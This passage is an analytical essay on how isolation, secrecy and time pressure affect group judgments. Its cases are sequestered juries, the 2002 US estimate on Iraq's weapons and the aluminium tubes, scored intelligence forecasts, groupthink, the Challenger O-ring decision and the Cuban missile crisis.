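Munsterman, an expert who had not observed the jury, guessed at another explanation for the speed. Sequestered jurors may obey the ban on discussing the case and still learn one another's opinions, for instance by seeing who rolls their eyes after a day of the coroner's testimony. If he is right, they may begin to agree months before they are allowed to discuss the case, without hearing the reasons a discussion would bring out. Kerr and Jung's mock jurors gave less weight to evidence they had already talked over, and sequestered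 jurors might do the same if their signals turn into talk.

Living together may also help. The National Center for State Courts advises that keeping jurors together during the court day, including breaks and lunches, builds rapport in long trials and leads to better deliberations. Legal commentators have speculated that living together can also produce cliques, that resentful jurors may take out their anger on one side, and that jurors may come to favour the prosecution because they spend so much time with court officers. All of these effects are plausible, but there is no quantitative evidence for any of them.

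Resentment can also defeat the purpose of the rules. Munsterman described a sequestered jury that secretly built a television antenna from a coat hanger to watch forbidden programmes. In Suavv's *Can We Come Back from the Worst Thing We've Ever Done?*, former juror Carol Menaker recalled feeling "held against my will". Jurors who feel this way may not reliably follow rules that depend on their cooperation.

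### Jurors without their phones

The New York figures come from the 1990s, when a juror at home mainly had to avoid the newspaper and the evening news. Welty notes that smartphones and tablets give jurors almost unlimited access to media reports, which often discuss inadmissible matters. Going home is therefore riskier than it was when Lippman collected the data, but data on 688 juries from before the smartphone provide little evidence of how much riskier.

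Taking away jurors' phones is a cheaper way to isolate them than putting them in a hotel. In *People v Taylor*, Del Giudice's jurors had to switch off their devices in the courtroom and hand them over during deliberations, but they went home with their phones in the late afternoon, and the court trusted them outside those hours. One juror went to hospital with injured ribs, and deliberations stopped for more than a day. The defence asked for a mistrial because the law allowed a break of only 24 hours, but the judge refused. Fifteen minutes after the juror returned, the jury sent word that it had a verdict, and it acquitted the defendant.

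No published study seems to have measured whether taking away jurors' phones changes their stress, speed or verdicts. Such a study would be easier to run than one on sequestering juries in hotels, because a court could collect phones from some juries and not others at almost no cost. Collecting phones could improve deliberation by stopping jurors from looking up the defendant or a technical term, but it could also rush it, because a juror who cannot check on a sick child may want to finish sooner.

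### Who decides what stays out

Unlike most closed groups, a jury begins deliberating only after the prosecution and the defence have both had the chance to present evidence, each with a strong motive to find whatever the other left out. A judge with no stake in the verdict has also heard arguments about which facts the jury should not have, and the court aims to shut out only what the judge has ruled improper. If the jurors are confused, they can send the judge a written question. A sequestered jury will still miss a useful fact that neither side found, but having two opposing sides makes that less likely.

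Most closed groups have no such filter. When Thiokol's managers left the call with NASA to talk privately before the Challenger launch, no neutral person decided what they should hear, and no one had the job of arguing against launching. A company that limits an emergency meeting to a few executives usually does so before anyone has gathered the evidence, and the executives who choose whom to exclude may have an interest in the result.

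Courts also exclude some evidence that is true and relevant, such as a confession that the police obtained illegally. They do this to protect people's rights, and accept that some verdicts will be less accurate as a result. A group judging whether a rocket is safe has no comparable reason to exclude true and relevant evidence.

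## What secrecy does to intelligence estimates of weapons technology

Intelligence agencies often keep true and relevant facts from people who could use them, including their own analysts, because those facts can expose the spies who supplied them. The analysts may then judge a weapons programme while knowing only part of what their government knows, and few outsiders can check their estimates.

The best-documented case is the October 2002 US estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found that all three claims were wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) examines whether the evidence available in 2002 supported the estimate. In *Case Study* (2005), the WMD Commission, a presidential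 commission, could also compare the estimate with what investigators found in Iraq.

### An estimate in 19 days

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment. The agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. On September 9, 2002, with Congress debating military action, Senator Richard Durbin asked the Director of Central Intelligence for one. Three other senators on his committee sent similar requests over the next eight days. Work had begun by the morning of September 12, and the heads of the agencies approved the estimate 19 days later, on October 1.

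The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the office that manages these estimates, told the Senate committee that an estimate typically takes three to six months and that 60 days would be very fast. The council's 1994 guidelines allowed a "fast track" of two to three weeks. During the Suez crisis of 1956, officials drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about 30 minutes and cleared it within hours.

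To save time, the officers in charge copied text from papers the agencies had already written. Analysts received a draft on September 23, met for a day on September 25 and saw a second draft on September 26. Analysts who object to a passage at such a meeting try to persuade their colleagues, and may add a written dissent if they fail. The council skipped the usual review by a panel of outside experts. Its vice chairman thought outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus".

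The copying also affected how the agencies' views were merged. The estimate's main text on the most contested technical question came from a paper the CIA had written that same month, so the other side in that long dispute could only add objections.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. Such tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for reactors or bombs. On April 10, the CIA told senior officials that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment.

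The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear specialists, disagreed the next day. Its analysts thought the tubes could be made into rotors but suited some conventional weapon better. By May 9 they had found one, an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already made. Iraq had declared the tubes for it to international inspectors in 1996, and the inspectors had seen more than 66,000 of them. The measurements in the Senate committee's report show how the two explanations compare:

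| | Inner diameter | Wall thickness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq wanted to buy | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
| Tubes for Iraq's 81 mm rocket | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
| Rotors in a 1950s centrifuge design | 68.6–76.3 mm | under 1 mm | 279–381 mm |

The CIA's analysts told others that the tubes matched the German scientist Gernot Zippe's 1950s centrifuge design, but only the diameter did. The Energy Department's specialists also pointed out that the tubes were half as wide as the rotor of a centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and that Iraq would have had to design a new machine around them. According to the WMD Commission, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these inferior centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research agreed that the tubes were probably for rockets.

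The CIA had some grounds for its position. Every agency accepted that Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors with some modification. Iraq was buying them through intermediaries, and it demanded such precise manufacturing that even the Energy Department found the specifications excessive for a rocket. But Iraq also used front companies to import ordinary goods, and inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when they copy a design, as Iraq was doing with an Italian rocket.

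After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. It also heard that the head of Iraq's military industry had demanded quick results, so engineers who lacked time to find out why their rockets were inaccurate simply tightened the tubes' specifications. Those strict specifications then helped to mislead intelligence analysts.

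### Where the dissent appeared

Readers of the classified estimate could find the disagreement. Its opening summary, the key judgments, stated that "most agencies" regarded the tubes and some other purchases as compelling evidence of a revived nuclear programme. A bracketed sentence noted that the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably not part of it. In a box in the same summary, the State Department's analysts wrote that Iraq's activities did not add up to a compelling case. Both agencies explained their views of the tubes at length later in the estimate. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that many readers never get past the key judgments.

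The phrase "most agencies" was accurate but misleading. The majority consisted of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the agency that intercepts communications and the agency that studies satellite pictures. The last two do not weigh all kinds of evidence. Among the four agencies that do, the vote on the tubes was two to two, and one of the two dissenters was the government's authority on centrifuges.

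On the wider question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, those four voted three to one that it was, because the Energy Department sided with the majority. Its analysts had been right about the most important evidence, but they reached this wrong conclusion from other evidence, including Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and a report, later found to rest on forged documents, that it was seeking uranium from Niger. The WMD Commission called the department's position flawed. The Energy Department analyst who took part in the meetings denied any political pressure, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

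The public saw much less of the dispute. On October 4 the Director of Central Intelligence released an unclassified paper with a similar summary. Readers learned that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the government's nuclear experts. The paper omitted the State Department's dissent. The officials who prepared it also removed phrases such as "we judge", which turned several opinions into statements of fact. One of them told the Senate committee that this was a matter of style, since nobody had yet decided whom "we" would refer to.

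Officials left out the agencies' names because they feared that if Iraq learned an American agency believed the rocket explanation, it could use that explanation as a cover story. The explanation was true, so the omission kept the best support for it from the public.

### What secrecy kept from the analysts

Secrecy also isolated the agencies from one another. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes and sent most of them only to senior officials, so analysts elsewhere could not read and challenge them. It tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. A CIA analyst explained to the Senate committee that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". In September 2002 the CIA hired contractors to assess the tubes, gave them only material it had selected and received their supportive report the next day.

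The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the intelligence agencies' authority on rockets, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. Its analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. The Energy Department had published them in an August 2001 paper, which the analysts told the WMD Commission they had not received. One analyst had learned of the Energy Department's position from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which both opposed it. The CIA's analysts then became more confident because the rocket experts agreed with them, but the two opinions were not fully independent, since the Army's analysts had heard mostly one side.

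Secrecy did more direct harm to the judgment about biological weapons. That judgment rested largely on one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who made up a story about mobile factories for making germs. A foreign intelligence service held him and did not let the Americans question him directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports of his claims. They all came from one person, but the WMD Commission noted that a steady flow of reports can look like confirmation. Some officials doubted Curveball, but the CIA did not pass on their doubts to all the analysts who worked on Iraq's biological weapons.

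But some of the missing facts were not secret. American rocket engineers told the Senate committee's staff that this alloy is the usual material for cheap rockets around the world. Anyone with permission to discuss the question could have asked them in 2001. In early September 2002, a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

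### Assumptions that dated from 1991

The analysts' existing beliefs better explain that refusal. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought. Iraq then lied to inspectors for years. In 1998 the inspectors left, and the agencies lost their best source of information. Because analysts had underestimated the earlier programme, they expected Iraq to be hiding another.

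The WMD Commission thought that the idea that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction began as a reasonable hypothesis and became a presumption. Analysts began to look for proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and they took contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. If an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq's aluminum tubes are for centrifuges, Iraq's claim that they are for rockets should leave the estimate at 80%, because Iraq would say this whether or not it was true. The CIA's analysts instead called the claim a cover story and treated it as support for their view.

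The same presumption influenced what the agencies collected. According to the Senate committee, the agencies told their officers to find out where Iraq kept its weapons, but never whether it had any. Analysts assumed that sources who denied the weapons existed were lying or ignorant.

The committee also criticised what it called layering, or building one judgment on another and leaving out the doubts about the first. Analysts took the presence of a certain tanker truck as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, took the supposed movements as a sign of new production, and then estimated a stock of up to 500 tonnes. If each of three such steps is 70% likely given the one before, and nothing else supports the conclusion, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

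The committee blamed "group think", but Janis's term does not fit the dispute over the tubes very well, since the agencies argued about them for 17 months and never agreed. It better fits the wider belief in Iraq's weapons, which hardly anyone questioned. The agencies had procedures for challenging such a belief, including red teams, whose members argue the other side, but nobody used them.

### Whether more time would have changed the answer

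Many of the analysts the Senate committee interviewed thought that haste had made the estimate worse. One from the Energy Department said the usual months of meetings and scientific debate had not happened. A CIA analyst regretted that a line about Iraq "vigorously" seeking uranium had carried no caveat. A State Department analyst who disagreed with the estimate's claim about drones said the pace was probably why he had not joined the Air Force's dissent on it. But many said their main conclusions would have been the same. The committee likewise concluded that the short deadline had caused none of the fundamental flaws. The WMD Commission said only that time pressure may have hampered the normal review.

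The committee had a stake in how it judged this question, because its own members had asked for the estimate on short notice. According to the National Intelligence Council's vice chairman, the October 1 date came from an arrangement between the committee and the CIA, though neither had any record of one. The analysts had a stake too, since it is easier to blame a deadline than one's own reasoning.

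The periods before and after the 19 days are better evidence. The agencies had been debating the tubes since April 2001, and the Energy Department had identified the rocket within a month. After October 2002 they had several more months and new facts. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November, and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The CIA replied that Iraq was fooling the inspectors, and as of March 2005 the CIA had still not published a reassessment.

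More days in September would therefore probably have improved the wording and perhaps added a dissent or two, without changing the conclusion about the tubes. An earlier start might have done more. The Director of Central Intelligence testified that he had not known of the dispute until that month, and he did not expect to hear of such disagreements until the agencies began to write a joint estimate. If they had begun one in 2001, he would have learned of the Energy Department's objections before war was under discussion. The Senate committee faulted the agencies for not starting an estimate until senators asked for one.

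Some critics suspect political pressure instead. Neither inquiry found evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the abrupt shift from earlier assessments suggests, but does not prove, undue influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) later complained that the WMD Commission had ignored reports of pressure, while noting the commission's admission that analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism". Such pressure leaves few documents, so the inquiries could not rule it out.

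### Scoring forecasts made with secret information

Both inquiries studied the Iraq estimate because it failed. Researchers have also scored the forecasts that analysts make in ordinary work.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, measured the accuracy of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts came from two teams in the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which covered the Middle East and Africa, according to Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. In one example that Mandel gives in Policy Options, an analyst called it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Mandel and Barnes counted "very unlikely" as a probability of one in ten and "almost certain" as nine in ten.

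The forecasts were very well calibrated and distinguished events that happened from events that did not. Senior analysts made this distinction better than junior ones, and accuracy was higher on easy questions than on hard ones. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later paper by the same researchers, examined 3,622 forecasts and found similar skill, along with underconfidence. It found no support for the suspicion that the analysts scored well only because their topics were easy. But the researchers could turn only 2,013 of the forecasts into numbers, so the scores don't cover the other 44%.

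Underconfidence worsens the Brier score only slightly. If events that analysts call 90% likely happen 97% of the time, their average score is 0.034, and saying 97% would have improved it to 0.029. Underconfidence may matter more in practice, because a minister may treat "90% likely" and "97% likely" quite differently.

These results show that people who work in secret can be accurate on routine forecasts that researchers later check. We can't tell from them whether secret information helped, because nobody without it answered the same questions.

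US intelligence agencies set up an internal prediction market in which staff with access to secret material used points to buy and sell shares in possible events. A share that pays 100 points if an event happens and last sold for 60 implies a probability of about 60%. Goldstein and colleagues (2015) compared this market with the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers had only public information. On 139 questions, one of the project's methods of combining forecasts was 34.7% more accurate than the market. For example, if the market's Brier score were 0.20, the project's would be about 0.13, where lower is better.

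The volunteers' forecasts beat a prediction market run inside the intelligence agencies, but news reports claimed that superforecasters had beaten professional analysts by about 30%. The forecasts came from the project's general survey, in which superforecasters were a small minority. They were compared with the agencies' market, not with the analysts' own reports or a survey of analysts. When the project ran a market itself, its lead over the agencies' market was less impressive.

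How researchers combine forecasts can matter as much as who makes them. Suppose three people start from even odds, see separate evidence and each conclude that an event is 70% likely. Their average is 70%, but three independent pieces of evidence that each favour the event by 7 to 3 together favour it by 343 to 27, a probability of about 93%. A formula that pushes averages away from 50% can correct for some of this difference, though it will overshoot if all three people have read the same report.

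Another study, Stastny and Lehner (2018), compared the agencies' prediction market with their written reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) describes how five analysts who had not written the reports made their own forecasts, read the reports and then put numbers on what the reports implied. The market did better than those numbers, and Stastny and Lehner suggested that the wisdom of crowds might be the reason. Mandel replied that the five analysts' personal forecasts had matched the market, so its advantage may not have come from the crowd. The reports may also have done worse partly because their words had to be translated into numbers.

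Most of these American results come from questions in a single tournament. *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, by Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, has since evaluated a market from 2023 and 2024 in which people bet real money on world events. This adds to the evidence on public forecasting, but it cannot show what secret information would have contributed.

### What the comparisons leave mixed together

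The agencies' market and the Good Judgment Project differed in at least three ways. Only the market's members could consult secret material. They traded for points alongside their other work, while the project's volunteers had joined a scored contest and some had received training. The market combined its members' opinions through a price, while the project used a formula. Secret material may have helped the staff even though the volunteers did better, because the volunteers' advantage could have come from their incentives and the way their forecasts were combined.

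To separate these effects, researchers could recruit analysts with security clearances and let a random half of them read the classified files on each question. Both halves would make forecasts in the same kind of survey, for the same reward, and the same formula would combine each half's answers. Any difference between the halves' combined forecasts would then be due to the files. Repeating the test with short and long deadlines would show whether reading secret material is worth the time when the deadline is short.

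Like a forecasting tournament, this experiment would need questions with answers that can be checked. Secret information should help most with questions about what a state is hiding now, such as the purpose of a shipment of tubes, but those are the questions researchers can score least often. Nobody could have graded the agencies' judgments about the tubes until investigators reached Iraq's factories.

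## What threat and a closed circle do to crisis decisions

Intelligence analysts mostly advise, and other people decide later whether to act, but in a crisis the judgment and the action may be only hours apart. The political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis in the 1960s as a situation that threatens a group's most important goals, leaves little time to respond and surprises the group. People can be in such a situation without recognising it. On the night before the Challenger launch, seven lives depended on a few rocket joints, the countdown was running and the cold was extraordinary for Florida. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, testified that the discussion he took part in that night was much like many earlier ones.

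### Janis's theory of groupthink

Janis wanted to explain why capable advisers sometimes agree on plans with obvious flaws. In Bowman's summary of Janis's theory, groupthink is most likely in a close-knit group that is under high stress and cut off from outsiders, with a directive leader and poor decision-making procedures. Stress makes members lean on one another for reassurance.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group cannot fail and that its cause is right. They explain away warnings together and stereotype outsiders. They keep quiet about their own doubts, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects, and some become "mindguards" who shield the group from information that might challenge its view. The group then considers too few options, searches poorly for information, neglects the risks of its favourite plan and makes no backup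 plan.

Later versions of the groupthink model give time pressure a larger role. Moorhead, Ference and Neck proposed one in 1991 after studying the Challenger decision, and Neck and Moorhead developed it in 1995. In their model, a pressing deadline and serious consequences help to cause groupthink, but an open-minded leader and a methodical procedure can prevent it. Bowman lists both papers among those that treat time pressure as a crucial condition. Because the revision came from studying the Challenger decision, that decision cannot also be used to test it.

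### The night of January 27, 1986

Thiokol built each booster rocket in segments and sealed the joints between them with pairs of rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. At ignition the joint flexes, and the rings have to fill the gap almost instantly. Thiokol estimated that it could rely on the backup to seal for only the first 170 thousandths of a second. Boisjoly, one of the company's seal specialists, compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

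NASA had called off a launch that day because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. When Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard how cold it would be, they asked for a conference call. According to the chronology of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol suggested at 5:45 p.m. that NASA wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, took this as advice to delay and proposed alerting the next level of management. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to alert that level.

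A longer call began at 8:45. Boisjoly pointed to a launch in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F and hot gas had blown past two primary rings, leaving jet-black grease behind them. He could not quantify the danger when asked. Someone then noted that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature in their experience.

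Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, one that might delay launches until April. Mulloy later testified that he did not believe the April remark had gone out over the telephone line, and that he could not remember whether he had made it during the private discussion that followed or after it. Thiokol's Joe Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the company's people in Utah switched off their microphone.

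About ten engineers and four managers joined the private discussion. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers did the final review by themselves. The testimony describes no formal vote, and Boisjoly said nobody polled the engineers. The managers concluded that the primary ring could lose three times as much material as it ever had and still seal, and that the backup would hold if the primary failed to seal.

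At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. The NASA staff had not heard the argument in Utah, so they had no way to know what the silence meant. In Florida, Thiokol's Allan McDonald went on arguing for a delay and was told it was not his concern. At 5 a.m., Reinartz and Mulloy told the director of Marshall, William Lucas, that people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that the matter was settled. Lucas did not mention it to the officials in charge of the launch.

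### Whether it was groupthink

Parts of Janis's description of groupthink fit the Challenger launch decision. Four Thiokol managers decided in a closed room, and people at NASA took silence for agreement. Reinartz kept bad news from his superiors, as a mindguard would, although Mulloy testified that the matter belonged at their own level and broke no launch rule. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* adds that NASA was overconfident because it had never lost a crew in flight, and that Thiokol's engineers were outsiders.

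But the people on the call were not a close-knit group protecting its harmony. They worked for NASA and its contractor, Thiokol, in three different places, and two engineers objected openly and repeatedly. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer", a commercial motive that could operate without groupthink. Mason denied that NASA's comments had made much difference, but Lund testified that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed.

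Lund described another change that Janis's theory does not cover. Normally Thiokol had to prove to NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That evening its engineers were instead trying to prove that it would fail, and they could not. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out at the hearings that nobody could have, because some seals had survived earlier flights with gas leaks. When a group has little time and poor data, the side that must prove its case will usually lose, so the choice of who must prove what can decide the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence.

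The deadline was also more flexible than it seemed. NASA often postponed launches and had already postponed this one. Thiokol's first suggestion would have delayed the launch by a few hours, although its later 53°F limit could have meant a longer wait. The shortage of time was partly real, but much of the pressure came from people who did not want another delay.

### The flights left out of the comparison

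The group compared the temperatures of flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred in both cold and warm weather. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the managers had left out the flights without damage. The full record looks quite different:

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
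| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

The first column of counts alone shows four cold flights and three warm ones, which suggests no strong effect of temperature. With both columns, the damage rate is 100% in the cold and 15% in the warm. If temperature made no difference, seven damaged flights scattered at random among 24 would include all four of the coldest with a probability of

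C(20, 3) / C(24, 7) = 1,140 / 346,104 ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. This overstates the evidence a little, because the dividing line between cold and warm comes from the same data.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley asked what NASA could have learned from a careful analysis that night. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints their introduction, which shows the two plots side by side. The points form a shallow U when only the damaged flights are plotted. Adding the undamaged flights puts a long row of zeros at the warm end and none at the cold end.

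They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no event. If *p* is the chance that any one of the six primary rings in these joints suffers damage at a temperature of *t* degrees Fahrenheit, their estimate was

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

At 75°F this gives *p* of about 0.03, so most flights would have no damage. At 31°F, the forecast for the launch, it gives about 0.82, or roughly five damaged rings out of six. Damage does not always destroy a shuttle, so they also estimated the chances of the later steps, up to the failure of the backup ring. They estimated at least a 13% probability of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have cut that probability to about 2%.

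These figures depend on extending a curve far beyond the data. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) stress in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* that the 23 earlier flights they used launched at temperatures between 53°F and 81°F, so the forecast was 22 degrees below anything on record. The true risk could have been well above or below 13%. But that uncertainty was a reason to wait, and it was the engineers' original argument. Lund testified that they did not know how much further below 53°F they could safely go.

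It would be unfair to blame the engineers for not drawing the full plot. In reply to Edward Tufte's argument in *Visual Explanations* that a proper chart would have stopped the launch, the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* says that the engineers knew the ring temperatures for only two flights, those at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for the rest of the data in September 1985 and had not received it. The engineers could not use air temperature at launch instead, because rings warm slowly. On the 53°F flight, for example, the air had been in the sixties.

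The testimony about the call also focuses on those two flights, so the group may have compared even fewer cases than the Commission's account suggests. A day's delay would have given NASA a chance to work out the missing temperatures. But Boisjoly had already waited months, so more time would have helped only if someone at NASA had treated the request as urgent.

The engineers had results from an experiment in which Thompson squeezed a ring between two plates at different temperatures, then drew the plates slightly apart, as happens to the joint at launch. At 100°F the ring kept contact. It lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But four test motors fired on the ground at between 47°F and 50°F had held. Thiokol's final message to NASA accurately called the temperature data inconclusive, yet the company treated the lack of proof that cold was dangerous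 as sufficient reason to launch.

### Years of accepted damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan thinks the decision originated long before that night. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes the research for Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch, which drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule, but found that the actions the Commission had called violations followed NASA's rules. For example, Mulloy had "waived" a launch restriction six times in a row, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had given the problem an extra review.

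Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly discovered O-ring damage and treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and let the next shuttle fly. When the shuttle came back safely, the accepted damage became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Managers and engineers both took part, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written many of the earlier risk assessments.

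The Commission's own evidence supports much of this. At one stage, Marshall predicted that a ring would lose at most 90 thousandths of an inch and could still seal after losing 95, a margin of about 5%. In August 1985 Thiokol told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying while it worked on the seals. On December 10 McDonald asked NASA to close its file on the erosion problem, although nobody had solved it. When the Commission asked why, Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Seven weeks after sending the request, McDonald pleaded with NASA not to launch.

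Vaughan also argues that the Commission's picture of good engineers and bad managers came partly from its deadline. It had three months, so its staff chose the witnesses and its members searched the archive by keyword. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the conference, but the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch and none who favoured it. Vaughan reconstructed the evening from the interviews with all 34 participants and concluded that conformity to the organisation's habits, not rule-breaking, had caused the disaster.

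When Vaughan sent the manuscript to the people in it, Boisjoly objected, "You make us sound like puppets." His objection has some force. Years of accepted damage explain why NASA's managers could treat a serious warning as one more manageable risk. That history doesn't explain as well why Thiokol changed its advice between 8:45 and 11 p.m., because it was the same at both times. In between, NASA, Thiokol's customer, had reacted badly, and Thiokol's managers had ended the discussion with their engineers.

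The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is better evidence for Vaughan's view. Foam struck the wing during launch, and engineers asked for satellite images of the damage. Managers refused because foam had come loose on earlier flights and NASA had come to see it as a repair issue. That assumption held for the roughly two weeks the crew was in orbit. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the official investigation echoed the findings about Challenger, but Vaughan took part in it, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

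### Seven days of secret argument over Cuba

Secrecy gave President Kennedy's advisers time to argue. An American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba on October 14, 1962, and Kennedy saw the pictures on the morning of October 16. In the JFK Library's transcript of a meeting that day, one participant expected to have to announce the discovery within the week. Kennedy kept to a public schedule to avoid causing alarm, and the government withheld the announcement until October 22. The University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* describes seven days of debate among the president and the advisers later known as ExComm.

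The discussion at first leaned towards force. The first morning's meeting ended with the Pentagon assigned to study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department studied how to act without alienating allies (University of Virginia Press publishes the record of that day). Two days later, after an untaped meeting, Kennedy dictated a summary saying that opinions "had obviously switched" from a first strike to a blockade (excerpted in the National Archives' *Leaders in Crisis*). The military chiefs still preferred a massive air strike without warning and told Kennedy so the next day.

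If the advisers had decided on October 16, they might well have chosen an air strike. They did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which those forces might have used against an invasion. The week's delay moved the group away from an option that was more dangerous than they realised.

Insulation did not have the effect Janis's theory predicts, perhaps because the group, though closed to the public, still allowed disagreement. It included diplomats and soldiers with different responsibilities, and some meetings took place without the president, which made it easier to speak freely. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, knew the Soviet leader firsthand. Thiokol's managers, by contrast, excluded the people who knew most about the seals from their decision.

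The week of debate may still deserve less credit than it usually gets. The armed forces had already prepared plans for a blockade, an air strike and an invasion, so the advisers did not have to invent the blockade. The president made the final decision and might have chosen the blockade without the debate. The peaceful ending does not prove that the procedure was good, because the outcome also depended on Soviet decisions and luck.

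### Tests of the theory

Experiments support Janis's claims about leaders and haste better than his claim about closeness among group members. In 1977 Matie Flowers had small groups discuss a school's problems under leaders trained to be either open or closed to other views. Groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but how well the members knew one another made no clear difference. Bowman cites later experiments in which time pressure made members defer more to a leader and made teams drop their standard procedure.

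Other results fit the theory poorly. In a 1981 experiment by Daniel Isenberg, also in Bowman's review, time pressure made participation in the discussion less equal but did not affect how efficiently the group decided. Zaccaro, Gualtieri and Minionis found in 1995 that teams strongly committed to their task coped better with time pressure, whereas Janis treated cohesion as a danger. Liking one another and caring about the task may have different effects, and the theory does not clearly separate these two kinds of cohesion. None of these groups faced a threat comparable to nuclear war.

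Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth (1987) examined 19 international crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. They used historical accounts to score each decision for seven defects, such as considering too few options, searching poorly for information and failing to plan for setbacks. Outside experts rated each crisis's outcome for American interests and its effect on the level of international conflict. Decisions with more defects tended to have worse outcomes, with a correlation of a little over 0.6 on both measures.

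That is a strong relationship, but 19 cases are too few to estimate it precisely. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.84. Historians who know that a decision ended badly are also likely to look harder for mistakes, as Vaughan thinks the Commission's investigators did, so the outcomes may have influenced the procedure scores. A severe crisis could also cause both hurried procedures and a bad result.

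In 1989, David Welch challenged the study's treatment of the Cuban missile crisis as a model of good procedure. Using evidence that had since become public, he argued that Kennedy's advisers had shown several of the seven defects. Herek, Janis and Huth replied that Welch had made major errors. Rescoring one crisis would not change the correlation much, but if experts cannot agree on how well the advisers deliberated in the best-documented of the 19 crises, the scores for the others deserve less trust.

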